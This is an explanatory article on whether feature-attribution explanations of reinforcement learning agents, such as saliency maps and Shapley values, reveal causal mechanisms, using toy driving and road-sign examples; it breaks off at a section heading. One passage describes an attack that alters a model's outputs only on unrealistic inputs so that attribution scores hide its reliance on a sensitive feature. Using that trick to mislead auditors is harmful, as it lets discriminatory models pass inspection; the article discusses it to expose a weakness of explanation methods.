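# Whether feature-attribution explanations of reinforcement learning agents reveal causal mechanisms

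## What attribution, built-in explanation and causal mechanism mean

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to show how much each part mattered to the model's output. Researchers compute these scores for many kinds of machine learning model, including reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that act in an environment, receive rewards or penalties, and adjust themselves to collect more reward. These agents play video games, and researchers have also tried them on traffic lights and power grids. Most of the strong ones choose their actions with a neural network too large for anyone to read, and attribution is one way to explain those choices. The alternative, built-in explanation, is to design the agent so that a person can read it, for example as a short decision tree. What either kind of explanation establishes about causes depends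 on the meaning of "cause", which has at least three senses in this subject.

### Policy, value and network

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at enemies. A reinforcement learning agent playing the game receives the screen image at each moment and picks an action, such as moving left or firing. Its policy is the function that maps what it observes to an action, written π(s) = a, where s is the observed state and a is the action. Some policies instead give a probability for each action.

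Value is a forecast. It is the total reward the agent can expect from now on if it keeps following its policy, and it usually counts distant rewards for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number a little below 1. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from the action-value Q(s, a), the forecast for taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An agent with good action-values has a policy ready to hand, since it only needs to take the action with the highest one. The standard rule for learning them, Q-learning, corrects the forecast after every step:

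Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old forecast and a better-informed one made a step later.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied this method to seven Atari games, using only raw screen images as input, and plotted the forecast during part of a Seaquest game. The forecast jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell to roughly its original level once the enemy was gone.

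Nobody told the agent what an enemy or a torpedo was. A deep neural network computed the action-values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer works on the numbers from the layer before, using weights that are adjusted during training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The Seaquest curve suggests that the network learned something about enemies and torpedoes, but it does not show what the network learned.

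### Scores for the inputs

There are three main ways to compute a feature attribution. The first differentiates the output with respect to each input number, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. The second perturbs the input by blurring or covering part of it, then records how much the output changes. The third computes the Shapley value, which averages how much a feature changes the output when it is added to each possible subset of the other features. If the input is an image, researchers usually overlay the scores on it as a heat map, called a saliency map. On a Seaquest screen, for example, the map might highlight the approaching enemy.

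In a survey of 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counted 54 that explain an agent's action by the importance of its input features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps. Ten of the 32 perturb the image, seven use gradients, and fifteen take their scores from attention weights, which some networks compute to emphasise parts of their input. Another thirteen of the 54 use SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values. Only 55 of the 238 works compared their explanations with those of another explainable reinforcement learning method.

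### Explained afterwards, or readable from the start

All of these are normally post-hoc explanations, computed from a trained model that wasn't built to be readable. A built-in explanation is the model's own structure, when that structure is readable and produces the decision it explains. *TREX* (2026), which is about explaining agents with several objectives, gives decision trees and policies written as programs as examples. In the game Seaquest, a tree might have a branch that makes the agent fire whenever an enemy is level with the submarine, and a person can follow that branch to learn why the agent fired.

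A decision tree can also be trained to imitate a network. If the tree then replaces the network in choosing the agent's actions, its branches are a built-in explanation of those actions. The tree is a post-hoc explanation of the network if the network still chooses the actions, and the first thing to check is the tree's fidelity, meaning how often it picks the same action as the network.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when.

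Even a copy that agrees closely with the original model can use different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in her data, so a copy could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, even though the original never used race. She also objects that saliency maps show which part of an image matters but not what the network does with it. In one of her figures, a picture's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute".

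People accept opaque models mostly because they expect interpretable ones to perform worse. Rudin calls the necessity of that trade-off a myth, particularly when the input features are already meaningful. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Her argument is harder to apply to a game screen, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. She grants that interpretability is much more difficult to define for images, though she thinks some forms of it don't reduce accuracy there. More recently, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones, and calls the trade-off an artefact of how people design models. This supports Rudin's view, but the evidence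 is about predicting text and may not apply to an agent that must act over thousands of steps.

The opposing case starts from the fact that useful networks already exist. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe how firms take a general-purpose network off the shelf, often lack the staff to design a readable one, and think about explanation later. These firms can't use methods that work only on specially designed models. Rudin's camp replies that firms should not choose models this way when the stakes are high. That is a fair point about which model to deploy, but it does little to help someone who has to assess a network already running, or who wants to know how a network does something that no readable program can do. Madsen and colleagues also warn that "built-in" often covers only part of a model. Attention computes a readable weighted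 sum, but in many models it sums quantities that an unreadable network has already mixed together, so a large weight at one position need not mean that the input at that position mattered.

Some researchers who study networks as they are want more than scores for the inputs. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a particular decision, which attribution addresses, from how it solves a whole class of problems, which they call mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Post-hoc explanations are meant to correlate with a model's behaviour, while mechanistic researchers assume that the trained network already contains a structure they can find. Researchers found such a structure in one small network trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. It had learned to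 add using Fourier transforms, a strange method that they understood only in retrospect.

### Observing a value and setting it

A falling barometer goes along with storms, and nobody brings on a storm by turning the needle. Low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to introduce the interventionist account of causation, which it traces mainly to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. On this account X causes Y if setting X to a new value, in the right way, changes Y. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X, as opposed to observing that it has the value x. With X the barometer reading and Y the storm:

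P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y)

Observing the needle carries information about the storm. Setting the needle cuts its tie to the air pressure, and the correlation vanishes.

"In the right way" needs spelling out, and Woodward gives four conditions. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when taking a pill helps a patient through expectation while the drug itself does nothing. It must not share a cause with Y that reaches Y by some other path. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. The effect of changing X from x′ to x is then a difference:

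Y under do(X = x) − Y under do(X = x′), in background circumstances B

The setting B matters because, unless the relationship is linear, the same change in X can have a large effect in one setting and none in another. Critics object that the account is circular, since an intervention is itself a causal notion. Woodward replies that checking the four conditions requires knowledge of other causal relations, but not of the one in question.

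A neural network is unusually easy to intervene on, because an experimenter can set any pixel or internal unit to any value, hold the rest fixed and run the network again. The difficulty is keeping the image consistent with the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the chain for a game-playing agent: the game state produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into scores for the actions, and the scores determine the action. Blurring some pixels breaks the first link. The network then receives an off-distribution input, an image that the game could never have produced and for which training never shaped the network's behaviour. Moving an object within the game and rendering the new screen preserves the link.

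### Three senses of "cause"

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its input is a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and on the dashboard a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, light and braking go together almost perfectly. So the network learns to brake when the light is on, scores well on the recordings, and drives badly on the road, where the light stays off until something else makes the car brake. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

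At one moment, the first network brakes with the light on and a pedestrian ahead. If the light is switched off in the picture, the network no longer brakes. This is an input effect, a change in the action when an intervention changes one input. By this standard, the light causes the network's braking, and an attribution that gave its highest score to the light would be correct.

The internal mechanism is the series of steps inside the network from picture to brake. One unit might detect the light and trigger the brake directly, or the network might combine the light with signs of the car's speed and still produce the same output for every picture tested. Switching the light on and off would not show which of these happens. This difference affects how to judge an attribution method. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) criticizes some methods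 because they can give different scores to models with identical outputs. That is a defect in a measure of input effects, but someone asking about internal mechanism would want different answers for networks that compute differently.

Environment causation is what causes what on the road, including what makes braking succeed. Braking was right because a pedestrian was ahead and the brakes stop the car; the light does nothing to protect the pedestrian. Switching the light on and off changes the network's output, but De Haan and colleagues point out that it would not change the human driver's braking. The light is a proxy, a feature the network relies on because it went along with what matters in training. A reader who took a correct attribution to the light as a reason why braking was wise would confuse how the model works with how the world works.

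The pattern in the brake-light thought experiment has also been measured. De Haan and colleagues cite driving policies in a realistic video game, where a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, yet covered little more than half the distance and averaged about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38, with a wide spread). These policies learned by imitation. An agent trained by reward learns from the results of its own actions, so it would have less chance to learn this mistake, but it could still learn to rely on a proxy that keeps earning reward throughout training.

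### Testing an explanation

An explanation of any kind should predict what happens under an intervention that nobody used to compute it. A perturbation map, for example, already records what happened when someone blurred each region, so blurring the regions again would confirm the map even if it were a poor explanation. The intervention must also suit the claim. Testing a claim about an input effect requires changing the input and observing the action. Testing a claim about internal mechanism requires changing a number inside the network. Testing a claim about what makes an action succeed requires changing the environment and checking whether the action still succeeds. A decision tree that braked in response to the brake light would still run people over, even though it would pass the input test perfectly because anyone could follow its branches.

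*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that an attribution must meet to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of interventions within some tolerance ξ.

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Δ is the change in output that the intervention causes, and Δ̂ is the change that the scores alone imply. The paper's stricter definition, for models built to be interpretable, requires calculating Δ̂ without running the altered input through the model. Gradient scores can easily imply the wrong change. Suppose a network's braking output is min(1, 2x), where x is the brightness of a light that is fully on at x = 1. When the light is fully on, a tiny change in brightness doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the light gets a score of zero. Yet turning the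 light off reduces the output from 1 to 0.

The second condition, validity, is that the interventions must be of a kind the model was trained on. Perturbation methods often fail this condition because a grey patch or a string of zeros is unlike anything in the training data, so the output shows how the network extrapolates. Madsen and colleagues meet it by hiding random words throughout training, so their language model is trained on many inputs with missing words. Few game-playing agents have had equivalent training. When an explanation of an agent without this training fails to predict the effect of a grey patch, the explanation may be wrong, or the patch may have caused behaviour that would never occur in play.

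## A two-feature driving policy: what Shapley values measure

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, by Daniel Beechey, Thomas Smith and Özgür Şimşek, describes a driverless car that follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the next, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. The car meets only two states, (right, 10) and (left, 2), and makes half of its decisions in each. With so few states, a reader can compute the Shapley values by hand and compare them with what the policy does.

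### Sharing credit among the features

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a bill needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass it together, and none can pass it alone. If the parties join the "yes" side in a random order, a party's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival produces the majority. The second party to join always produces the majority, and each party is equally likely to be second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even the one with two seats.

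In a game with n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out i. The characteristic function v gives the payoff that each coalition achieves. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which the members of C, and nobody else, arrive before i.

To explain a policy, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of an action as the payoff. They require the scores to satisfy four axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the action's probability when the agent observes every feature and its probability when the agent observes none. Linearity means that if an agent alternates between two policies, each feature's score is the average of its scores under the two, weighted by how often the agent follows each.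 Symmetry gives equal scores to features that add equal amounts to every coalition, and nullity gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four.

The axioms do not determine v. For the car, v(arrow) is the probability of turning right given the arrow but not the distance, but the policy is only defined for complete signs. Retraining the agent with features missing would produce a different agent solving a different problem. One could also replace the distance with a placeholder, but a network trained without the placeholder would not have learned to treat it as "unknown". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek reject both options and instead average the policy's behaviour over the missing values. There are two common ways to take that average.

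### Two policies with the same scores

The conditional characteristic function averages over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here s_C stands for the known values and S for a state drawn from the agent's own experience. The marginal characteristic function holds the known values fixed and fills in the others from the agent's experience, whether or not the combination ever occurs:

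v(C) = E[ π(s_C, S_rest, a) ]

Now take two policies. The arrow policy turns whichever way the arrow points and ignores the distance. The mileage policy turns right at 10 miles and left at 2 miles and ignores the arrow. On the road they behave identically. With two features, Shapley's formula reduces to

φ(arrow) = ½ [ v(arrow) − v(neither) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(distance) ]

and the same with the features swapped. These are the values for turning right at the first junction:

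| Policy and function | v(neither) | v(arrow) | v(distance) | v(both) | Arrow's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow policy, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mileage policy, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arrow policy, marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mileage policy, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The conditional function gives both policies the same scores. On the signs the car meets, 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so either feature alone predicts the turn, and the formula splits the credit equally. These scores correctly describe what each feature reveals about the action, but they are wrong about input effects for both policies. If someone changed the distance in the arrow policy's input from 10 to 2 and left the arrow alone, the car would still turn right, yet the distance gets half the credit.

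This is consistent with nullity because the axiom applies to the game defined by v, in which knowing the distance raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses a stricter axiom, called Dummy, which gives zero to any feature that never changes the model's output. Conditional Shapley values violate Dummy, but the marginal function satisfies it here and identifies which feature each policy uses.

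### Signs that never appear

The marginal calculation separates the two policies by running them on (right, 2) and (left, 10), signs that the car never encounters. The rules above define what each policy does on these signs. A trained network that receives both features has no such rule, and both signs are off-distribution for it.

Let p be the probability that such a network turns right at (right, 2), and q the probability that it turns right at (left, 10). At the first junction the marginal scores for turning right are

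φ(arrow) = (1 + p − q) / 4

φ(distance) = (1 + q − p) / 4

These are the arrow policy's scores when p = 1 and q = 0, and the mileage policy's when p = 0 and q = 1. A network that turns the same way at both unseen signs, whether right or left, gives each feature a score of 0.25. The gap between the two scores is (p − q)/2, so it depends only on signs that never appear. Two training runs could therefore produce cars that drive identically at every sign that appears but have opposite explanations.

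People can also exploit this gap. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an earlier attack on models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background. The attackers changed the models' outputs only on unrealistic inputs, so the models discriminated as before on real people, but the sensitive feature's score fell to zero. An engineer could likewise make the arrow policy look like the mileage policy by changing only p and q.

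### The dispute over impossible inputs

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined its scores with the conditional function. Because that function was hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the marginal function was the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

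Their argument rests on the difference between observing and setting. Observing a right arrow also reveals that the distance is 10 miles. Setting the arrow in the car's input leaves the distance as it was. In Pearl's notation, the expected output after setting the inputs in C is

E[ Y | do(X_C = x_C) ] = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) ]

which is the marginal function. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a model that has two binary inputs, always equal, and simply returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the conditional function gives the unused input a score of 1/4, the same number as in the road-sign case.

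They also distinguish a feature of the world from the number someone feeds into the algorithm. A sign with a right arrow and 2 miles may not exist anywhere, but a programmer can still enter that pair as the car's input. They claim to measure only how those inputs affect the output, not how features influence one another in the world.

They supported the argument with experiments on linear models, taking the correct score of feature j to be its coefficient times its difference from the average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). The marginal scores were closer to this standard than the conditional ones, both on simulated data and on readings from smartphone motion sensors. These results add little to the argument, because choosing a standard based on the model's coefficients already assumes that a feature matters only if the model uses it.

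On the other side, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that with census data, the marginal function can combine "never married" with "husband". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek make the same objection for agents, arguing that if the policy's input isn't a valid state, a change in its behaviour has no clear interpretation. They also favour the conditional function because, among all policies that see only the features in C, it gives the one closest to the original in mean squared error. The differences between coalitions therefore measure how much the agent's behaviour depends on having the missing information.

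They also argue that the marginal function's main advantage, giving unused features a score of zero, matters little because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. This argument is weak because if a network gave the distance a tiny non-zero weight, the marginal score would be close to zero, while the conditional score would still be 0.25.

The two camps disagree about whether behaviour at (right, 2) matters. It doesn't if the car only drives this one route. But in another city where some right arrows appear 2 miles from the destination, the arrow policy still works and the mileage policy goes the wrong way. De Haan and colleagues' brake-light network fails in the same way. The conditional function would split the credit between the brake light and the pedestrian, which would hide the proxy that someone checking the network needs to find.

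*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that both functions are legitimate but suit different questions, one about a particular model and the other about correlations in the data. The marginal function is better suited to questions about causes, since it at least sets inputs instead of observing them. But its score combines the effects of ordinary inputs with those of inputs on which the network's behaviour is arbitrary, without showing how much each contributes. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

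### Attempts at a compromise

Taufiq and colleagues tried to keep the interventions and drop the unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features and then averages only over results that fall in a region Z of realistic data:

v(C) = E[ f(X) | do(X_C = x_C), X ∈ Z ]

This protects the scores from changes in the model's behaviour outside Z, and in their tests the scores were less sensitive to correlations than conditional scores were. But it doesn't help with the road-sign example. If Z contains only the two signs that the car meets, then setting the arrow to the right leaves (right, 10) as the only permitted sign, and so does setting the distance to 10. Each feature again scores 0.25 under both policies, because no realistic input can show which feature a policy uses when the two always change together.

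*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the interventions differently, by letting a change in one feature affect another, as may happen in the real world. This would matter if the features were a car's speed and its stopping distance. But in the road-sign case, the car's location determines both the arrow and the distance, and repainting the arrow would not change the distance. The causal version therefore gives the same scores as the marginal one and depends on the same two unseen signs.

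*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that even a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and free of ties for any kind of model in which correlated features allow equally good versions to disagree. Suppose that one training run produces the arrow policy and another produces the mileage policy, with equal success. A faithful ranking puts the arrow first for one and the distance first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both, since the runs differ only by chance. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it allows ties. The result has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. In the road-sign case, the marginal function produces an unstable ranking and the conditional function produces a tie.

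Recent methods for agents still use the conditional function. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses it to account for correlations between features, and *ReShap* (2026) uses it in a procedure that turns a trained policy into a readable copy. A tie between features could lead to the problem Rudin described, in which a copy makes the same choices as the original but bases them on different features. For example, a readable policy could imitate the arrow policy by branching on mileage.

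### Actions, returns and forecasts

So far the scores have explained the car's choice of turn, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* calls behaviour. The paper distinguishes behaviour from outcome (the return the agent goes on to collect) and prediction (a forecast of that return by the agent or an observer). Each of the three has its own characteristic function.

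The car loses 1 point for every turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. From the first junction it makes two turns, so its return is 8. Turning left there would also return 8, because that route to the destination is the same length. To compute an outcome score, one withholds features from the car at a single junction, lets it act on whatever remains, and gives it the full sign everywhere else. At the first junction the return is 8 whichever features the car receives, so the arrow and the distance both score 0, even though the arrow affects which way the car turns.

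At the second junction, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1, while a left turn gives a return of 9. Without the sign, the car turns left half the time, so its expected return is 4. The sign therefore adds 5 points to the expected return, and the conditional function assigns 2.5 to each feature. For the arrow policy, the marginal function would assign all 5 to the arrow.

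Prediction scores are different again. The correct forecast is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, and someone who knew neither feature would forecast 8.5. Each feature scores −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. The distance has these scores because a larger distance means more driving, but the arrow has them only because, on this route, it points right when the destination is far and left when it is near.

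Researchers had already applied SHAP to agents' value functions and read the results as explanations of how the agents act. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that this can mislead. In one of their grid worlds, moving north is the best action in every square, so an agent that knew nothing about its position would do equally well. The formula, applied to the action-values, still gave the agent's vertical coordinate a score of −0.5 in one square, because squares nearer the goal have higher forecasts. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the formula missed squares that mattered. The agent had to block a winning line, but all nine squares scored zero because every game between perfect players is a draw, so the forecast was always zero. When Beechey and colleagues computed scores for performance instead, the opponent's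 two marked squares stood out.

Outcome scores come closest to environment causation, because computing them means letting the car act differently and observing what happens. But the calculation changes only what the agent knows, not the environment. A score of 2.5 for the arrow means that the car would do worse without that information. Repainting the arrow would not move the destination, so the score doesn't mean that the arrow helps to bring the destination nearer.

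Researchers can also use the scores to guess at why they came out as they did. In a game of Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek found that unopened squares hiding mines had negative outcome scores. They suspected that seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check, they computed how much each unopened square contributed to the probability of opening that same square, and found positive contributions. The check was useful because the outcome scores alone did not guarantee this result. But it used more scores from the same conditional function, so it was not an independent test by intervention.

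### A limit on what scores can reveal

Besides correlated features, another problem is that Shapley values compare the model's output with an average, and many different models can share both. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this comparison can reveal little in the worst case.

Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and must answer a yes-or-no question about the model near a particular input, such as whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when that is correct. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin, fair or biased, gets a total of 1. For any rule that uses only the scores, the theorem says that, over the worst cases in the class of models,

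sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so the rule has no guarantee of beating the coin. The method must be complete, which is efficiency under another name, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. SHAP qualifies, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. The class of models must be rich enough to vary far from the input without changing near it, as neural networks can, and some of the data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

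A small example shows why this holds. Suppose three policies decide whether to brake based only on the car's speed. Suppose also that the five speeds below are equally common and the car is now doing 30. The table gives each policy's probability of braking at each speed.

| Speed (mph) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Falling near 30 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
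| Flat near 30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each policy brakes with probability 0.6 at 30 mph and 0.4 on average. A complete method must therefore give speed a score of 0.2 in all three cases, and that score doesn't show whether the car would brake more at 40. The general proof similarly fixes an arbitrary behaviour near the input, then adjusts the model elsewhere until the average produces the desired score. Linearity extends this to many features, because if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, SHAP computes each feature's score from its own term.

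The result describes the worst case in a large class of models, and in a smaller class the scores can be informative. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows the average can work out the sign of the coefficient. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete, though they are still unreliable for larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved their result for the marginal version of SHAP and left the conditional version to future work, but the two versions are the same when the features are independent.

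They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, and they show that this can work better than complex attribution methods. In the braking example, running the policy at 30 and 40 mph answers the question. For the road signs, running the network at (right, 2) and (left, 10) gives both p and q, whereas the marginal scores give only the difference between them. Those two runs are also easier to interpret than a score of 0.5, because anyone can see that they use signs the car never encounters.

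### The cost of every subset

Two features have four subsets, counting the empty one. A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and each requires an average over the agent's states. The 4 × 4 Minesweeper board has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which give 65,536 subsets. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek say this is near the limit of exact computation. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion subsets.

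*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes FastSVERL, a method that replaces the sums with two trained networks. The first network learns the characteristic function. Given a state with some features replaced by special values, it learns to predict the probability that the policy would give to an action in the full state. Several full states can look the same once features are missing, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the conditional function. Unlike the policy, this network is trained on inputs that contain the special values. The second network learns to output the Shapley values for any state, and a final correction makes them satisfy efficiency.

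They tested the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the true values. The mean squared error for outcome scores fell below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1 points when each wrong guess loses 1 point. They also trained the second network directly on single sampled states, which removed the need for the first. This halved the training time and gave more accurate scores, because errors in the first network could no longer carry over. When the policy was still learning, the explanations lagged behind it unless the explaining network received many more updates than the policy. Ratios of 10 or 50 to 1 kept the error fairly low.

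FastSVERL reduces the computation needed for conditional Shapley values without changing what they measure, so even a perfect approximation would give the arrow policy and the mileage policy the same scores. In larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features, training settled after about a million updates, and larger games needed barely more. Nobody can compute the true scores for games of that size. The second network's training error was small, but Beechey and Şimşek caution that this shows only that it had learned to match the first network's estimates, which could be wrong.

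## Hint pixels and scrambled networks: tests where the right answer is known

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built a saliency map by making many small changes to an agent's input and rerunning the network for each one. They then tested it on agents whose most useful input they had planted themselves, so they had good reason to expect the map to highlight that input. This experiment is still among the best evidence that saliency maps track how inputs affect a network's output.

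### A map made by blurring

Their agents received each game as a series of greyscale frames, 80 pixels square. The network used the current frame and a memory of earlier ones to compute a number, called a logit, for each action. It then converted the logits into probabilities, with the highest logit giving the most probable action.

To score one point (i, j) on the current frame I, they first make a blurred copy A of the whole frame, then mix the two:

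I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

M is a mask with a value for each pixel. It is highest at (i, j) and fades almost to zero about 15 pixels away, so I′ is blurred around that point and sharp elsewhere. They run the network on I′, leave its memory of earlier frames as it was, and compare the new logits z′ with the original logits z:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

The sum is over the actions a. They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 extra runs per frame, and stretch the grid of scores over the image. A second map uses the network's forecast of future reward instead of the logits.

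Suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0, so the ball scores ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the preferred action switches from left to stay. Blurring another region raises all three logits by 1, so that region scores ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 and would appear brighter on the map than the ball. But blurring it doesn't change the action probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

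Each score comes from an intervention on the pixels, so a high score shows that blurring the region changes the network's output. It doesn't establish that the object in the region matters, because the game never draws a blurred ball and the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar image. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network's memory may still hold enough information about the ball's path to make up for the blur. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because the usual alternative, a grey square, adds new edges and colour.

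### Hints at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues took a strong agent as the expert and added a few pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. One set of agents learned to predict the expert's action from these frames. A control set learned the same task from frames whose added pixels had random values. After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

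In all three games, the saliency maps were bright over the hint pixels for the agents with true hints and over parts of the game for the controls. The controls had pixels in the same place, so the difference can't be due to blurring an unusual row of dots. Blurring the hint alone separates its effect from that of the game screen, whereas conditional Shapley values would divide the credit between them, as they did between the arrow and the distance.

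The test was easy, though. The agents learned by imitation, and the hint showed them the right action on every frame. An agent that learned from reward would have had to discover that the hint was useful, and few objects in an ordinary game indicate the right action so reliably. The hint was also set apart from the rest of the game, so one blur could cover it without affecting much else. The map could be much harder to read if two cues overlap or the network needs both together.

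The hint-pixel test partly assumed its right answer, that the agents relied on the hints. The training set-up made this very likely, but showing the agents false hints and seeing whether they followed them would have tested it directly. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to interpret ordinary agents' strategies, such as tunnelling through the wall in Breakout, without a comparable check.

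### What people learn from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-trained agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent | Hint-trained agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with map | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

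The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the hint-trained agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. The sample is small, and nobody watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. But many students mentioned the dots at the top of the screen when explaining why they changed their minds, and they could hardly have learned about those from the play alone.

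People do much worse when the answer doesn't show up as a bright spot on the map. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the goal. With saliency maps, people were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For each goal, the most popular answer was wrong. Videos of what the agent had done in similar situations during training raised accuracy to 53.0%. People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

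The maps may still have been faithful. A map can correctly show that a nearby ghost affects the next move without showing whether the agent has learned to avoid the ghost or to be caught by it. Greydanus and colleagues' squared score has the same limitation because squaring removes the direction of the change.

### Scrambling the network

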